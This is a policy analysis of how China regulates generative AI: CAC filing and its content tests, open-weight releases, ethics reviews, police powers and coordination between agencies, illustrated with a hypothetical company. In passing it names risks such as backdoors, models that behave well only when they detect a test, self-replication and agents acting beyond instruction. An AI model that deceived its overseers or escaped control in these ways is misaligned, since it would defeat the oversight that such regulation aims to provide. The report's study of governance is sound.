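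The trigger depends on a service's audience, not on what its model can do. A storytelling app with a million users fits the phrase better than a model that designs molecules for a few dozen laboratories, even though the molecule model could be far more dangerous.

### What the measures leave out

Article 2 of the 2023 measures, which limits them to public services in mainland China, expressly excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. Han Kun (2023) reads this as an exemption for research and internal applications. The measures therefore leave out:

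- training a model and experimenting on it;
- using a model inside the company, for example to write code or run research;
- offering a service only to people outside mainland China.

A company that sells access through a programming interface (API) can still fall under the rules, because the definition of a provider includes such companies. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that a company sells only to other businesses for their internal use.

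Suppose the Hangzhou company finishes training in January, lets its engineers run agents on the model from March, and applies to launch the chatbot in June. From January to June, the measures don't require it to tell the CAC that the model exists. The filing standard does set requirements for training, such as filtering the data and checking the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), and assessors can ask for records of this work. But they see those records only when the company wants to launch, so it never has to show them if it keeps the model for its own use.

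### From the company to the national office

The company begins by assessing itself. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the document that first set out the filing tests in detail, explains how. The whole procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its training data, model and safety measures, or hires an outside assessor to do it.
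2. It writes a report that marks every requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If it has done the assessment in-house, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of legal compliance must all sign.
3. It applies through the internet office of its province, in this case Zhejiang.
4. Specialised CAC teams audit the service. Singer and Sheehan report that these audits concentrate on whether it answers politically sensitive questions acceptably.
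5. The national CAC accepts the filing and adds the service to its public list.

A company can submit a report that admits it does not meet a requirement. TC260 allowed it to describe another measure with the same effect, or a plan for meeting the requirement later. This leaves room for negotiation, and local governments have reasons to help companies. Beijing's internet office gives companies one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By February 2026, 216 models had completed the process in Beijing, more than anywhere else in China.

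The national CAC makes the final decision and explains little about how it does so. Its latest notice gives the number of services that completed filing, but not how many the CAC refused or how many companies gave up, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the system is.

The number of services has grown quickly. The table combines figures from Singer and Sheehan, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Sabio, ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) and the CAC. Where a source gives only totals, the number of new entries is the difference between them.

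| Period | New filings | Total filings | New app registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | not given | not given |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | not given | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January to June 2026 | 240 | 988 | 163 | 598 |
| July and August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

Singer and Sheehan describe their 2023 and 2024 figures as approvals for the "algorithm registry". The figures almost certainly belong to the generative AI filing system, since adding MLex's 2025 figure gives exactly the 748 filings that MLex reports for the end of that year. The counts are of services, so, as ABC Color notes, they do not show how many models or AI companies China has. Very few of the 1,245 services can be frontier systems.

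### What the tests measure

The tests are now in GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, though according to its text, this one supports filing, registration and testing. TC260 manages the standard. The drafters included CNCERT and a research institute of the public security ministry, along with companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

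The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, the same ones as in the 2024 document. The company has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 | 400 |
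| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to physical or mental health | 20 | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | | **1,130** |

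The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 questions. Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test which questions the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse and must cover at least the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. This second bank prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every question about China.

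The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least once a week. The library has to cover the same two groups, with at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and legal risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

Suppose the Hangzhou company uses the smallest samples that the standard allows and gets these results:

| Check | Sample | Result | Required | Outcome |
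|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 3,872 clean (96.8%) | At least 96% | Pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98.4% clean | At least 98% | Pass |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 931 clean (93.1%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 940 clean (94%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 288 refused (96%) | At least 95% | Pass |
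| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | 18 refused (6%) | At most 5% | Fail |

The chatbot fails the standard's output requirements because it refuses too many harmless questions. The limit is 15 refusals out of 300, so the company has to get it to answer at least three more of them without letting it answer many more of the questions it should refuse.

How much of this concerns forbidden content depends on how broadly one defines the term. The eight risks in the first group make up about a quarter of the list and 35 percent of the minimum questions. Adding the discrimination group raises the share of minimum questions to 75 percent, and the keyword library and the refusal bank have to cover only these two groups. The standard's own term, "illegal and unhealthy information", mainly refers to the first four groups, which contain 29 of the 31 risks.

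None of the tests measures dangerous capability. A question about terrorism can show whether a chatbot will produce propaganda on request, but not whether the model could help a determined user make a pathogen more infectious or break into a power company's network, or whether it could copy itself to another server. Testing for these capabilities requires expert questioners, long tasks, software tools and a serious attempt to get around the model's refusals. The standard's technical security requirements, such as code audits, monitoring for malicious inputs and separating the training system from the public one, mainly protect the model from attackers.

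The scoring method would also work badly for extreme risks. If the company's bank contains 2,000 questions and the company draws 1,000 at random, about ten will come from the 20 on trade secrets. A chatbot that leaked a secret every time would lose about one percentage point and could still pass easily. If TC260 added biological weapons to the list on the same terms, a chatbot that answered all of those questions would also lose about one point. Averaging is reasonable for rude or inaccurate answers because each does little harm, but one good recipe for a pathogen could cause a catastrophe.

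In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The warning was in the general provisions, outside the chapters that companies had to assess, so companies did not have to test for these dangers. The 2025 standard, which companies use for filing, omits the passage, though TC260 has taken up extreme risks in other documents.

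It is also uncertain how strictly the CAC applies the standard. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that its more demanding parts are enforceable while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Open weights

Many of China's leading developers publish their models' weights. On 17 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world at the time, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The filing system does not directly address such releases, because the measures regulate services that generate content for the public, and offering weights for download is not obviously such a service.

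The rules apply to whoever turns the weights into a product. According to Sabio, a second company that downloads the Hangzhou company's model and runs it on its own servers for Chinese customers has to file, even if the Hangzhou company has already filed its own chatbot. If it uses the Hangzhou company's API, it only has to register. The 2024 document also required anyone building on another company's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator. That rule too is missing from the 2025 standard.

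This approach works reasonably well for controlling content, since Chinese users mostly reach a model through an app and the CAC can hold the app's owner responsible. It does much less to prevent misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can run the model's weights privately and remove the safety training without ever offering a service to the public. People outside China can do the same.

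The CAC's treatment of AI that runs on phones shows what controlling a distributed model would require. In July 2026 it announced that seven such services had completed filing, including those of Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung. Under the national standard, the provider has to activate the service through official channels, keep logs on the device, update its keyword library and send out security patches. A phone maker can do this because it still controls the software, but a developer that has published its model's weights does not control the copies.

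### After launch

Once the CAC has accepted the filing, the Hangzhou company must show the model's name and filing number prominently in its app. It must watch for attacks, take complaints and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of its service. If a user keeps entering forbidden material, the company must suspend that user's service. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each company choose its own limit.

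The standard also requires the company to repeat its safety assessment after an important update, but the company can do this in-house. This is a weakness for frontier risk because an update can make a chatbot much more capable, and a regulator that examined only the first version may know little about what later versions can do.

The company may have to report incidents. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes rules from September 2025 that give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet office. A separate TC260 guide for generative AI calls for immediate reporting of incidents such as a serious breach of core socialist values or a large data leak, if the incident happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have a bad effect on society.

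The CAC also looks for companies that have skipped the process, mainly through campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). A 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI first targeted unfiled models, poor management of training data and missing labels. It then targeted uses of AI such as spreading rumours, making pornography and impersonating others. Mondaq reports that by June 2025 platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 items, acted against over 1,400 accounts and taken down over 2,700 "agents". Most of these agents were probably custom chatbots that users had built on a platform, rather than systems capable of long independent work.

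Another campaign started in April 2026. In the first phase, according to Merits & Tree's summary of the CAC's results, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over six million pieces of illegal information and took down nine open-source datasets. Huawei now checks for filing numbers and labels in its app store, which makes the filing system harder to avoid. The company MiniMax reported blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its AI, which is about the closest thing to frontier misuse in the published results. The CAC chose to target false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid posting in the second phase.

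Most published results are removals. Local penalties mainly concern unsafe content and failures to file or register, according to Mondaq, and often start with officials summoning the company. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet office summoned the operators of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with fictional characters, over vulgar content. For a company that depends on Chinese users, the threat of removal from app stores is probably worse than a small fine.

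### Labels and AI companions

Two newer sets of rules deal with harms that do not depend on forbidden content. The first addresses the risk that people mistake AI-generated content for something real. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to give such content a visible label, such as a watermark stating that AI made it, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The deep synthesis rules already required labels, but the new rules and their accompanying standards set out in more detail how to add them. In Shanghai, more than 30 companies have joined a scheme to recognise each other's hidden labels. Merits & Tree's February 2026 digest reports that the CAC's system also acted that month against people spreading unlabelled false information.

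The rules on human-like interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, cover chatbots that act as friends, partners or companions. The CAC issued them jointly with the planning commission, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator. According to Merits & Tree, a provider may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, or design its product to replace real relationships, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It also may not exploit a user's illness or age to push them into unreasonable spending. Minors and older people get extra protection. One such service completed its filing in September or October 2026, according to the CAC's November notice.

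These rules give the CAC a reason to study how a system behaves over weeks of conversation, since each sentence may be unobjectionable on its own. They also prevent a provider from escaping liability by blaming a machine's "autonomous behaviour", a principle that could be useful if an agent ever caused serious damage. But the rules address "deception" only in a limited sense. The labelling rules deal with people whom a fake video might fool, and the companion rules with users who might forget that they are talking to a machine. Neither set of rules requires anyone to look for the kind of deception that concerns researchers who worry about loss of control, in which a model misleads its own developers, for example by behaving well only when it detects a test.

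### Could the same system test frontier models?

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks, and that frontier developers maintain a written safety policy. In that policy, a developer commits in advance to test for particular dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds, and states what safeguards it will adopt if a model crosses one. They accept that current Chinese rules mainly deal with content and ordinary security, but see the existing pre-launch assessments, monitoring and incident response as a foundation to build on.

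This approach has strong advantages. China already has a procedure that companies take seriously and provincial offices to run it, and a company cannot legally offer its chatbot to the Chinese public without going through it. Building an equivalent from scratch would take years. Tests under the standard also examine a model's answers before any separate filter alters them, which is the right place to start looking for dangerous knowledge. TC260 could add a chapter to the standard without waiting for the legislature to pass an AI law. This could be fairly quick compared with legislation, since the 2025 standard came about 14 months after the 2024 document. Some developers may already have results to submit. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities, though it has not published the findings.

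They also overstate the significance of the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025, arguing that these show regulators' willingness to impose safety standards based on capability. The thresholds show that regulators are willing to set numbers, but the numbers measure how often a chatbot gives acceptable answers. A highly capable model that usually answers acceptably would do better on them than a weak model that often doesn't.

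The CAC would need different staff and methods to test capability. Its teams know how to judge political answers, but few people anywhere can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. The test questions could also be dangerous if they leaked from a provincial office. The system handles more than 60 new services a month, and nearly all of them need no such test. A frontier requirement would have to single out a few developers, perhaps by the computing power they use for training, and the current filing trigger cannot do that.

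Beijing is proud of having cut the process to two months, and local officials competing for AI companies would not welcome a long examination by biologists and security experts. A demanding test at launch could even make things worse if developers responded by keeping their strongest models in-house for longer, where the measures don't apply.

On balance, an extension looks worthwhile for one part of the problem. Someone who wants to misuse AI may well begin with a public chatbot, and testing before launch could measure how much help it would give. The CAC could leave the testing to specialists and refuse any filing from a frontier developer that lacks the specialists' report, so it would not need to become expert in biology.

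The same report would come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, or harm from a model whose weights were already public. To cover those cases, the duty to test would have to begin before anyone outside the company could use the model. TC260 cannot create that duty by revising its standard, because Article 2 of the measures would still exclude the model. Creating it would require an amendment to the measures, or a new rule or law.

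## What the science, industry and public security ministries control

China already has one procedure, the ethics review of research, that can cover a model before anyone outside the company uses it. The science ministry introduced the review in 2023, and the industry ministry has led it for AI since March 2026. How much the review could do about a dangerous model depends on what these ministries can make a company do. The science ministry has had fairly little power to compel companies since its reorganisation in 2023.

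### The science ministry after the 2023 reform

In March 2023 China's legislature passed a plan that created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, and made the science ministry its executive office. Under the plan, translated by Georgetown's CSET as *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, the commission reviews national science strategies, chooses major research projects, plans the use of the national laboratories and coordinates military with civilian research. State Councillor Xiao Jie told lawmakers that China needed the change because of international competition and "external containment and suppression", according to the government website gov.cn. Ding Xuexiang of the Politburo Standing Committee chairs the commission and the science minister, Yin Hejun, runs its office, according to Sheehan.

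The reform moved the top level of science policy from the State Council to the Party. In *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier leading groups mainly coordinated, while the new commission can make policy and issue documents in its own name. They count the commission as the fourth top-level body that China has created to drive large technology projects in response to a foreign threat. The first, which dates from 1962, coordinated 26 ministries and produced China's nuclear weapons.

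The ministry paid for this promotion with much of its everyday work. China Daily and Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) describe the main transfers:

- The industry ministry took over policy for high-tech industries, along with the national high-tech zones and other science parks.
- The planning commission, the environment ministry and the health commission took over plans for using technology to promote social progress.
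- The agriculture ministry took over rural technology.
- The human resources ministry took over the management of foreign experts.

The science ministry also stopped evaluating and managing individual research projects. Officials had wanted this separation of "athletes from referees" since a 2018 reorganisation, which Naughton and colleagues say did not achieve it. The ministry kept its responsibility for basic research, the national laboratories and major national projects. Sheehan notes that it is still more directly involved in allocating money than the White House science office, to which ministry staff compare it.

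The industry ministry has since turned an agency it received from the science ministry into a High-Tech Department with new divisions for "future industries" and critical technologies, according to China Policy's *Industry ministry sets up high-tech department for future industries*.

These changes explain why the science ministry now plays a mostly indirect role in domestic AI rules. The commission it serves is responsible for getting technology built, and none of the tasks in the reform plan involves supervising AI companies. The ministry also gave up the high-tech zones, which had brought it into regular contact with these companies. The plan even demoted the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission from a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council to an expert committee under the new Party commission.

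The ministry can still influence AI policy as an adviser to Ding's commission. It would probably be the first ministry to notice a general change in the science, such as AI systems taking over much of AI research, and Chinese scientists worried about such a change would have a natural contact there. It also has some hold over researchers on state-funded projects. But companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI can train models with their own money, and the science ministry has no general power to order them to stop.

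### Two sets of ethics rules

The science ministry and nine other bodies issued the Trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews in September 2023. The Central Science and Technology Commission had approved them, according to the accompanying notice. The measures cover research on people and animals, and any other research that may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

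Research triggers the duty to seek a review, whether or not it leads to a product. A company therefore cannot avoid this duty by keeping a model in-house, as it can with the CAC's generative AI measures.

The industry ministry published separate draft measures for AI on 22 August 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The public could comment until 22 September (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on trial measures*, 2025). CSET, which translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says the committees' job is to make sure that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Party.

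Sources give different dates for the final version. Sheehan places it in 2025, while Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives 3 April 2026. The notice itself, which appears in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), is dated 20 March 2026. The Chinese text has the same date, and its last article brings the measures into force on the day of issue. The ministries released the notice on 2 April, and the industry ministry announced the measures the next day, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures had been in force for about two weeks before the public announcement.

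| | General measures | AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Science ministry | Industry ministry |
| Date of issue | 7 September 2023 | 20 March 2026 |
| In force from | 1 December 2023 | 20 March 2026 |
| Signatories | Ten, including a military science body but not the CAC | Ten, including the planning commission and the CAC but no military body |
| Projects that need outside expert review | Seven kinds, three of them involving AI | The same three kinds involving AI |
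| Who can change that list | Science ministry | Industry and science ministries, with other departments |

The science ministry still coordinates the overall supervision of research ethics, and the general measures apply where the AI measures leave gaps. But the industry ministry now leads on AI ethics and interprets the AI measures. It was the first signatory of the new notice, followed by the planning commission, while the CAC was eighth. This order supports the view that the lead agency signs first and the others follow in an order fixed by protocol. The public security ministry signed neither set of measures.

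### How a review works

If the Hangzhou company wants to train a more powerful successor to its chatbot model, the AI measures set out the main steps. The general measures, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), supply some of the details.

1. The project leader assesses the ethical risks and applies to the company's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected users, and includes plans for monitoring risks and handling emergencies. The project leader also signs a promise to follow ethical rules.
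2. The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. A project with no more risk than everyday life can go to two members for a simplified review. Anything riskier normally goes to a full meeting.
3. At least five members attend the meeting, with expertise in fields such as AI, ethics and law. They may invite outside experts, who cannot vote. Approval takes two-thirds of the members present.
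4. The committee decides within 30 days of accepting the application, though it can extend the limit in complicated cases. It can approve the project, send it back for changes and a second review, or reject it. The applicant has three working days to appeal, and the appeal goes to the same committee.
5. If the project is on the special list, the company must then ask for an outside expert review. A private company applies to the department that its province has chosen for the purpose, while a central state-owned enterprise applies to the relevant ministry. The panel has at least five specialists in the field, together with experts in areas such as ethics and law. It replies within another 30 days.
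6. The company's committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion.
7. The committee reviews the project again at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list. It can suspend or end the project if the risks have changed.

A company without a suitable committee can pay an outside "service centre" to do the review. Local governments and ministries can set up and supervise these centres. A centre may not carry out both the first review and the expert review of the same project.

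The committee also trains researchers, advises them on risk assessment, helps investigate complaints and decides whether a project is on the special list. The general measures require at least seven members, including some from other organisations, and set rules on conflicts of interest. The company must protect the committee's independence, but it also sets up the committee and pays for its work, so members would need some courage to stop the company's most important project.

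The system is less strict than the regulation of medicines, although Geopolitechs compares the two because projects remain under review after approval. An AI company mostly has to convince its own committee, while a drug company has to convince a state agency with its own reviewers. The measures also don't require any particular test of a model's capabilities. The outside panel checks whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, and under the general measures it must consider the "actual situation" of China's scientific development. A panel could easily read this as a reason not to hold up a company competing with American laboratories.

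The committee's review covers six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Controllability is the most relevant to loss of control. Under it, the committee asks whether the system can cope with open environments and extreme situations, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies. These are sensible questions about a model that might escape human direction, but a user's ability to interrupt a chatbot is not evidence that the developer could stop an agent that had copied itself to another server. A thorough committee could investigate that too, but a less careful one could approve the project after only reading that users can interrupt the system.

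### Would training a frontier model need outside review?

The special list in the AI measures has three entries:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health.

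All three come almost word for word from the science ministry's 2023 list. The other four entries concern biology and brain implants. One covers the creation of new species with a major effect on human health, so it might apply to a laboratory that used AI to design a dangerous organism, but it would not apply to the company whose model the laboratory used.

The third entry probably doesn't cover the training of a general-purpose model, although it sounds as if it were written for frontier AI. It applies to systems that a developer builds *for* risky situations, such as driving a car or running a chemical plant. A developer training a language model has no particular situation in mind and can truthfully say that other people will decide how to use it. The entry could also be read more broadly, because *anquan* means security as well as safety. On that reading, a coding agent with access to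 a company's servers could count as working in a situation with security risks. The developer's own committee would choose between the two readings.

The entry on public opinion is more likely to apply. It repeats the idea behind the CAC's filing trigger, which the CAC already interprets broadly. But this entry covers development as well as public services. A frontier model that can write persuasively in Chinese for millions of people fits it well. The Hangzhou company's new model would probably need outside review for its possible influence on public opinion, even if its hacking ability were far more dangerous.

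But Article 26 lets the company skip the expert review if the project is already subject to filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and if those rules take ethics into account. In its April 2026 explanation of the measures, the industry ministry presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The Hangzhou company could argue that its new chatbot will go through CAC filing anyway. The experts would then never see the project, and the CAC would see it only when the company was ready to launch, with tests that do not measure dangerous capabilities.

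Read strictly, the exemption should not cover a model that a company plans to use only internally, because the CAC's filing rules do not apply to it. The model would then need an outside review that a public chatbot could avoid. That would be good for managing frontier risk, though it was hardly the ministry's aim. A company could still avoid the review by saying during training that it intended to launch the model one day.

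The exemption covers only the expert review. A company with a listed project must still register it within 30 days of approval on a national platform run by the science ministry. The entry includes the project plan and the results of the committee's ethics review, and the company must report on the project's progress by 31 March each year. The ministry shares this information with other departments. If companies comply, the platform could give the government a record of a frontier model while it is still in training, but the ministry would still need somebody to recognise which projects are dangerous.

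The industry and science ministries can update the list as needed, so they could add the training of general-purpose models above a certain amount of computing power without waiting for a new law. They could also exclude such models from Article 26. This would be one of the quickest ways to have outside experts review frontier training. But it would achieve little unless the panels also received test results and each province had people who could understand them.

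The provincial system is still at an early stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The report lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that made the programme necessary. The ministry's explanation of the measures mentions discrimination and deepfakes. Neither document mentions a model that escapes control or helps someone make a weapon.

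### What happens to a company that skips the review?

The violations listed in the general measures include starting a project without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging documents and carrying out a listed project without the expert review. The measures do not set a fine for any of them. The responsible agency has to punish the company under other laws, and the AI measures name four: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.

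This weakens the measures considerably. The ministries issued both sets by notice, as documents that rank below departmental rules and cannot create their own penalties under Chinese law. The large fines in the Cybersecurity Law are for breaches of that law. A company with a secure network and properly handled data could skip the ethics review without clearly violating any of the first three laws.

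The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress fits better because it deals directly with unethical research. The authorities can order a correction and, if the state funded the project, end it and recover the money. Serious cases can lead to public criticism and a temporary ban from state-funded research. These penalties would deter a university more than a company funded by investors.

The general measures also make each organisation primarily responsible for investigating its own violations. If the organisation or its managers are the suspects, the case goes to the department above it, or to the provincial science department if there is no such department. Most private AI companies presumably have no department above them, so their cases would go to the provincial science department.

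The measures that Geopolitechs translates do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with the CAC, although Geopolitechs writes that companies must now do so. Such a requirement would give the review real force, since the CAC could refuse the filing. The CAC could introduce one for public services.

The committee's power to suspend a project is the closest the measures come to a power to halt training. The committee can use it at any time, whether or not there has been a public launch. But the committee is the company's own, and if it approved a dangerous training run in good faith and with the required paperwork, the measures would give no ministry a clear power to overrule it.

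### The industry ministry's networks, standards and tests

Under China's telecoms regulations, a company needs a licence from the industry ministry or its provincial offices to rent out space and servers in a data centre. The ministry can therefore find out who operates much of the country's commercial computing power, on which AI depends. It would know less about a data centre that a company built purely for its own use. In either case, the ministry doesn't learn from licensing which models are being trained.

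The industry ministry may be the best placed of the three to see one kind of frontier risk, the use of AI to find flaws in software. Since September 2021, joint rules from the ministry, the CAC and the public security ministry have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry's platform within two days of learning about them. If a new model made such flaws much easier to find, the ministry might notice a sudden rise in reports. But the rules put the duty on the maker of the faulty product, so an AI developer whose model found flaws in other companies' software would not have to report them.

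The ministry's second source of influence is technical standards. At the end of 2024 it set up its own AI standards committee, whose remit includes large models, datasets, testing and AI risk. CAICT, the ministry's think tank, serves as its secretariat. Another ministry institute runs a national subcommittee on AI standards.

Their work overlaps with that of TC260, the CAC's standards committee. Testing a large model for security could reasonably belong to any of them. In principle, TC260 writes national standards on security, while the ministry's own committee writes industry standards on building and using AI. This division works for the accuracy of a factory inspection system, but less well for an agent that controls factory machines, where a reliability problem can also be a security problem. TC260 has the advantage that the CAC uses its standard for filing, whereas a company can ignore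 an industry standard unless a customer or another agency asks for it. TC260 has also begun to write standards on frontier risks.

CAICT also tests AI systems, and Sheehan considers it a significant player in AI testing. This gives the ministry access to technical skills that the CAC's content specialists lack. If China decided to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, CAICT would be an obvious candidate to do part of the work. But it would need the right to demand models, because a developer that submits a finished product to get a certificate has no similar reason to submit an unreleased model that has just done something alarming.

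The ministry has a close relationship with industry. Its staff know the products, and companies may speak more openly to a ministry that wants them to succeed. But it is now responsible for both the growth of high-tech industries and AI ethics. Article 1 of the AI measures lists the healthy development of the AI industry as one of their aims, and a whole chapter covers services for companies. An official who wanted to delay an important Chinese model would have to argue against colleagues whose job is to promote it.

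The industry ministry could take action against a data centre that broke the conditions of its telecoms licence. It could also ask a company to let CAICT examine a model, and many companies would find it unwise to refuse. Neither its telecoms powers nor the ethics measures clearly allow it to order a developer to hand over an unreleased model or to stop a lawful training run.

### Why the police usually arrive after the harm

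The public security ministry has co-signed the CAC's main AI rules since 2021. Under the generative AI measures, it and the other signatories supervise AI services within their existing responsibilities. The police handle violations that are also crimes or breaches of public order, but none of these roles makes them responsible for approving models.

Their main preventive power is the graded protection system for networks, which the Cybersecurity Law made compulsory. It works as follows:

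1. The operator places each of its systems in one of five grades, depending on how much harm an attack on it could do to individuals, public order or national security.
2. From the second grade upwards, the operator files the system with the local police.
3. The operator adopts the security measures for its grade, such as access controls and logs.
4. An approved outside organisation tests systems in the third grade every year.

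This could help the Hangzhou company prevent the theft of its model's weights, since a properly protected training system is harder to break into. The police can also inspect internet companies on site or check their systems remotely for weaknesses. But the grade depends on the consequences of an attack *on* the system, so the police would check the security of the company's servers without examining what the model could do. A company with excellent network security could still train a model that was very good at breaking into other networks.

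Chinese criminal law covers much of the misuse that worries AI researchers, including breaking into computer systems, damaging them and supplying tools for doing so. The police can seize equipment, question suspects and arrest people, which no other agency in this section can do. Chinese state media reported that in late 2023 police in eastern China arrested four people who had used ChatGPT to improve ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The police learned of the attack from a company whose systems had already stopped working.

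That order of events is typical for legal as well as practical reasons. The police need grounds to suspect a crime before they can use their strongest powers, and training a large AI model is not a crime. The offence of supplying hacking tools mainly covers programs made specifically to break into systems or control them illegally. A general-purpose model that can write both accounting software and malware does not fit that description, even if it is better at hacking than any tool sold to criminals.

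Loss of control would be an even harder case. The Chinese offences of breaking into and damaging computer systems require intent. If an agent attacked another company's network without being told to, the police would probably investigate, because at first it would look like any other attack, but they might find that nobody had intended it. The developer could still face penalties for poor network security or liability for the damage, but criminal law would be a poor basis for deciding whether the model was safe to switch on again.

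Chinese law punishes preparation for a crime, so the police can sometimes act before anyone is harmed. They could, for example, arrest a group that was using AI to plan an attack on a power station or to make a biological weapon. They also have extensive surveillance powers and informants, and may learn of such a plan before anyone else, so the public security ministry is the best placed of the three to detect deliberate misuse by criminals or terrorists. It could arrest the people involved and seize their computers, but it has no ordinary power to stop a developer from training its next model because someone might misuse it.

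## Who coordinates the ministries

The police, the industry ministry and the CAC each have some of the powers needed to deal with a dangerous model, but they have the same rank, so none can order another to act. If the police wanted the industry ministry's testers to examine a model and the ministry refused, somebody above both would have to decide. The leadership has reportedly asked the planning commission to coordinate the agencies on AI policy.

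### How agencies of equal rank reach agreement

Agencies settle many disagreements by issuing a joint rule. Under China's Legislation Law, when a subject falls within the powers of two or more departments, they must either issue a rule together or ask the State Council to write a regulation. The lead agency needs the other signatories' approval, so any of them can hold up a joint rule until a clause it objects to is changed. This process works fairly well for deciding what companies must do, but less well for deciding which agency must act in an unforeseen case, because the signatories of the AI rules mostly agree to supervise within their existing responsibilities.

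Agencies can also form a working group chaired by an official from one of them. The chair cannot overrule another ministry, but can collect information from every member agency and tell the leadership which one is blocking an agreement.

A dispute that is still unresolved after all this goes up to a vice-premier, the premier or a Party commission. According to Sheehan, all the central agencies that make AI rules report to a Party commission. Leaders at this level have many other duties, so they don't usually deal with the details of a rule, and a dispute has to be important to reach them. Much of what a commission's members read about a dispute comes from the commission's office. The CAC is the office of the cyberspace commission, so it could be a party to a dispute over AI and also write the briefing papers on it. The science ministry has the same advantage in the science and technology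 commission.

### Which leader oversees which agency

The Party publishes little about these commissions. The public learned from a news report on a speech by Ding Xuexiang that he headed the science and technology commission, as Zheng recounts in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*. Ding still held the post in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026).

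The table shows the main connections and how well the evidence supports them.

| Agency | Leader | Connection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Cai Qi | Chairs the cyberspace commission | Sheehan and press reports |
| Science ministry | Ding Xuexiang | Chairs the science and technology commission | Xinhua |
| Planning commission | Ding Xuexiang | Is responsible for it as executive vice-premier | Sheehan, who describes this as a formal duty |
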